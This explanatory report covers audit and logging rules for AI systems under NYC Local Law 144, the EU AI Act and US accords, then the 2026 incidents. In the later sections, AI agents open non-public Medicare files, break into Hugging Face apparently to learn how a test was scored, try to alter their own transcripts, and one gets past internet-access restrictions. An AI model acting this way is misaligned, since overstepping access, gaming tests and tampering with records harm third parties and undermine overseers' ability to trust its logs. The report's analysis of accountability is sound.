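If a tool puts through 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The theory was that applicants would avoid employers with poor results, and that employers would therefore choose fairer tools.

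The rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or what evidence to collect.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports (5% of the sample) and 13 notices (3%).

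Nobody could tell whether the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might have completed an audit and withheld it. Researchers can therefore count only the employers that comply, a condition the study calls *null compliance*.

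The investigators could not see how much weight each employer gave to the software in hiring, much as an auditor cannot see a field missing from a log.

Employers also had reasons to stay silent. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, the top rate for 365 days. A discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published audit with a poor ratio might help someone bring one. This may be why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results could have kept them private or changed their hiring process so that the law no longer applied. Most of the tools in use may also have scored above 0.8, since vendors know the threshold and aim for it. The public record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

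More audits appeared later. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Enforcement depended on someone complaining to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection about a tool that the employer might never have mentioned. Applicants could not sue under the law, and *Null Compliance* found that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

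The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the department had looked at 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. These instances remain potential because the same uncertainty about scope applies, but differences between employers can't explain the gap between the two reviews.

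In a newsletter reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller says that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants most need a regulator's help in those cases.

The department promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 it had a commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. These changes may help, but employers will still have discretion to decide whether the law covers them. A simple change to the law might remove that discretion by requiring every large employer to declare either that it used no covered tool or where to find the audit. Failing to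 declare would then be a violation, and the department could investigate false declarations. Web browsers achieved a similar effect when they began to reject certificates missing from public logs.

In Illinois, a discriminatory result from using AI in hiring can itself be unlawful, whereas in New York the offence is failing to measure or publish the result. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must also give notice that they use AI, and may not use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

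### Duties to keep logs in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on the records of AI systems. Its main logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems, a category that includes software for assessing people's creditworthiness and so would include the bank's lending assistant.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, spot substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation.
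- Article 19 requires the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same minimum on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. It must also monitor the system and report serious incidents.

Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, so they may have to hold the logs for longer. For other deployers, six months is short, because a job applicant who learns eight months later that a program rejected her may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the evidence.

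Article 12 is also vague about what the log must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit systems, so the bank could log every decision and still omit the field for human sign-off.

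None of the three articles requires a tamper-evident log. A bank that kept its records in an ordinary database, where an administrator could edit them, could meet the wording of all three. The Act does require a provider to give the authorities the logs if they make a reasoned request. A provider or deployer that neglects these duties faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

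The authorities can't yet enforce these duties. They were due to apply to systems like the bank's from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July that year postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including credit, hiring and public benefits. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

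One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight. It gives no presumption of compliance until the standards bodies adopt it and the EU publishes a reference to it. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard devoted to the logging of AI systems, was at the formal draft stage in 2025. These documents are the obvious place to specify which fields a log needs and how to protect it, and the delay gives their writers a chance to do so. The delay also means that a bank designing its log in December 2026 has to guess what the authorities will eventually accept.

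Data protection law applies in the meantime. If the lending assistant emails an applicant's file to a stranger, the General Data Protection Regulation normally requires the bank to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak.

### American states and the White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and the future of state laws is uncertain. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, made public in June 2026, that would, for three years, stop states from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. New York City's hiring law would probably survive because it regulates the use of AI. Whether Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 laws on AI auditors survive would depend on how far a court regarded them as regulating development.

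The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

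An external auditor at each of these companies would improve on the unmonitored White House commitments of 2023. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it, so this auditor would count as internal in Birhane and colleagues' sense. Its value will depend on which records it may see and whether it may publish findings the company dislikes.

The three main regimes compare as follows:

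| | Tamper-evident records | Access for outsiders | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Not required by the logging articles | Authorities can request logs | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Not required | The public can read the audit report, if the employer posts one | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
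| White House accord | Not among the reported terms | An external auditor | None |

The first column is the most surprising because it looks empty even though the methods are old and inexpensive. Lawmakers have concentrated on whether records exist, so an authority that suspects the bank of editing its log would have to rely on ordinary investigation, such as comparing the log with copies of the letters applicants received.

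### The Medicare files

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how long it can take to respond to a breach. In the first, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government was informed on 10 September.

The notification came 84 days after the event. The company took at least 44 days to learn of the event, and up to 74 if it found out at the end of August. The news then took another 10 to 40 days to reach the government.

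The first delay is the more worrying one. The exact date is known, so somebody evidently had a record of what the agent did, but apparently nobody at OpenAI read it and understood it for six weeks or more. A tamper-evident log would not have shortened this delay, because the event could go unnoticed without anyone altering the record. An automatic search of the log for connections to government systems might have shortened it, if someone had written one.

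The second delay can be justified, because a company has to confirm what happened before it reports it, and a hasty report may be wrong. But until the owner of the files is told, it can't close the opening, check its own records for other visits or warn anyone affected, and some of those records may reach the end of their retention period.

Legal deadlines cover only this second part. The EU's AI Act generally requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Whether or not opening these files would have counted as a serious incident, such a deadline would have run from August, not June. The 72-hour limit in data protection law also runs from awareness. If the bank's assistant leaked a payslip in June and the bank noticed in August, the bank could notify the authority two days later and meet the deadline, even though the applicant's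 salary had been in a stranger's inbox since June. To shorten the delay before discovery, a law would have to specify how often someone must examine the log.

The consequences are hard to trace to this event alone. By 25 September OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, and within hours the company itself decided to pause training of its latest models. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to the probing. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to a separate incident on 20 September, in which an agent got past a restriction on its internet access during a training run that OpenAI then stopped.

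### The Hugging Face intrusion

The response was much faster when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July:

| | Medicare files | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 11 to 13 July |
| The affected organisation knows | Informed on 10 September | Discloses the attack on 16 July |
| OpenAI knows that its agents were responsible | August | Concludes on 20 July that they probably were |
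| Detailed public account | | 26 August, from OpenAI and outside investigators |

OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began, compared with more than six weeks in the Medicare case, most likely because Hugging Face noticed the attack and said so publicly. Hugging Face had a strong incentive to watch its own systems. The events also differed in scale, and hundreds of agents attacking a company are easier to notice than one agent opening files. Even so, the contrast suggests that a victim with its own records can be better placed to detect a breach than an operator relying on its log.

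OpenAI then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate using the agents' own records. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, and concluded that their actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

The number of participants rests on recorded actions, which investigators can check against Hugging Face's systems. The evidence for the conclusion about motive is weaker because it comes partly from what the agents wrote. The investigators detected some agents' attempts to tamper with their transcripts, but nobody can rule out that other attempts succeeded.

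The investigation had more of the features Birhane and colleagues look for than most audits have. The investigators belonged to other organisations, had access to detailed records and published their results 46 days after the attack began. But METR described its own investigation as brief, and the access depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A company with more to hide, or under less public pressure, could have refused access.

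METR and Redwood had no power to impose consequences, and the first ones again came from OpenAI. It paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of several AI companies, including OpenAI. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Hawley and the commission can both demand documents, and the commission can also go to court. If either uses these powers, the agents' records will face a harder test than in a cooperative review, because opposing lawyers will ask who could have changed them.
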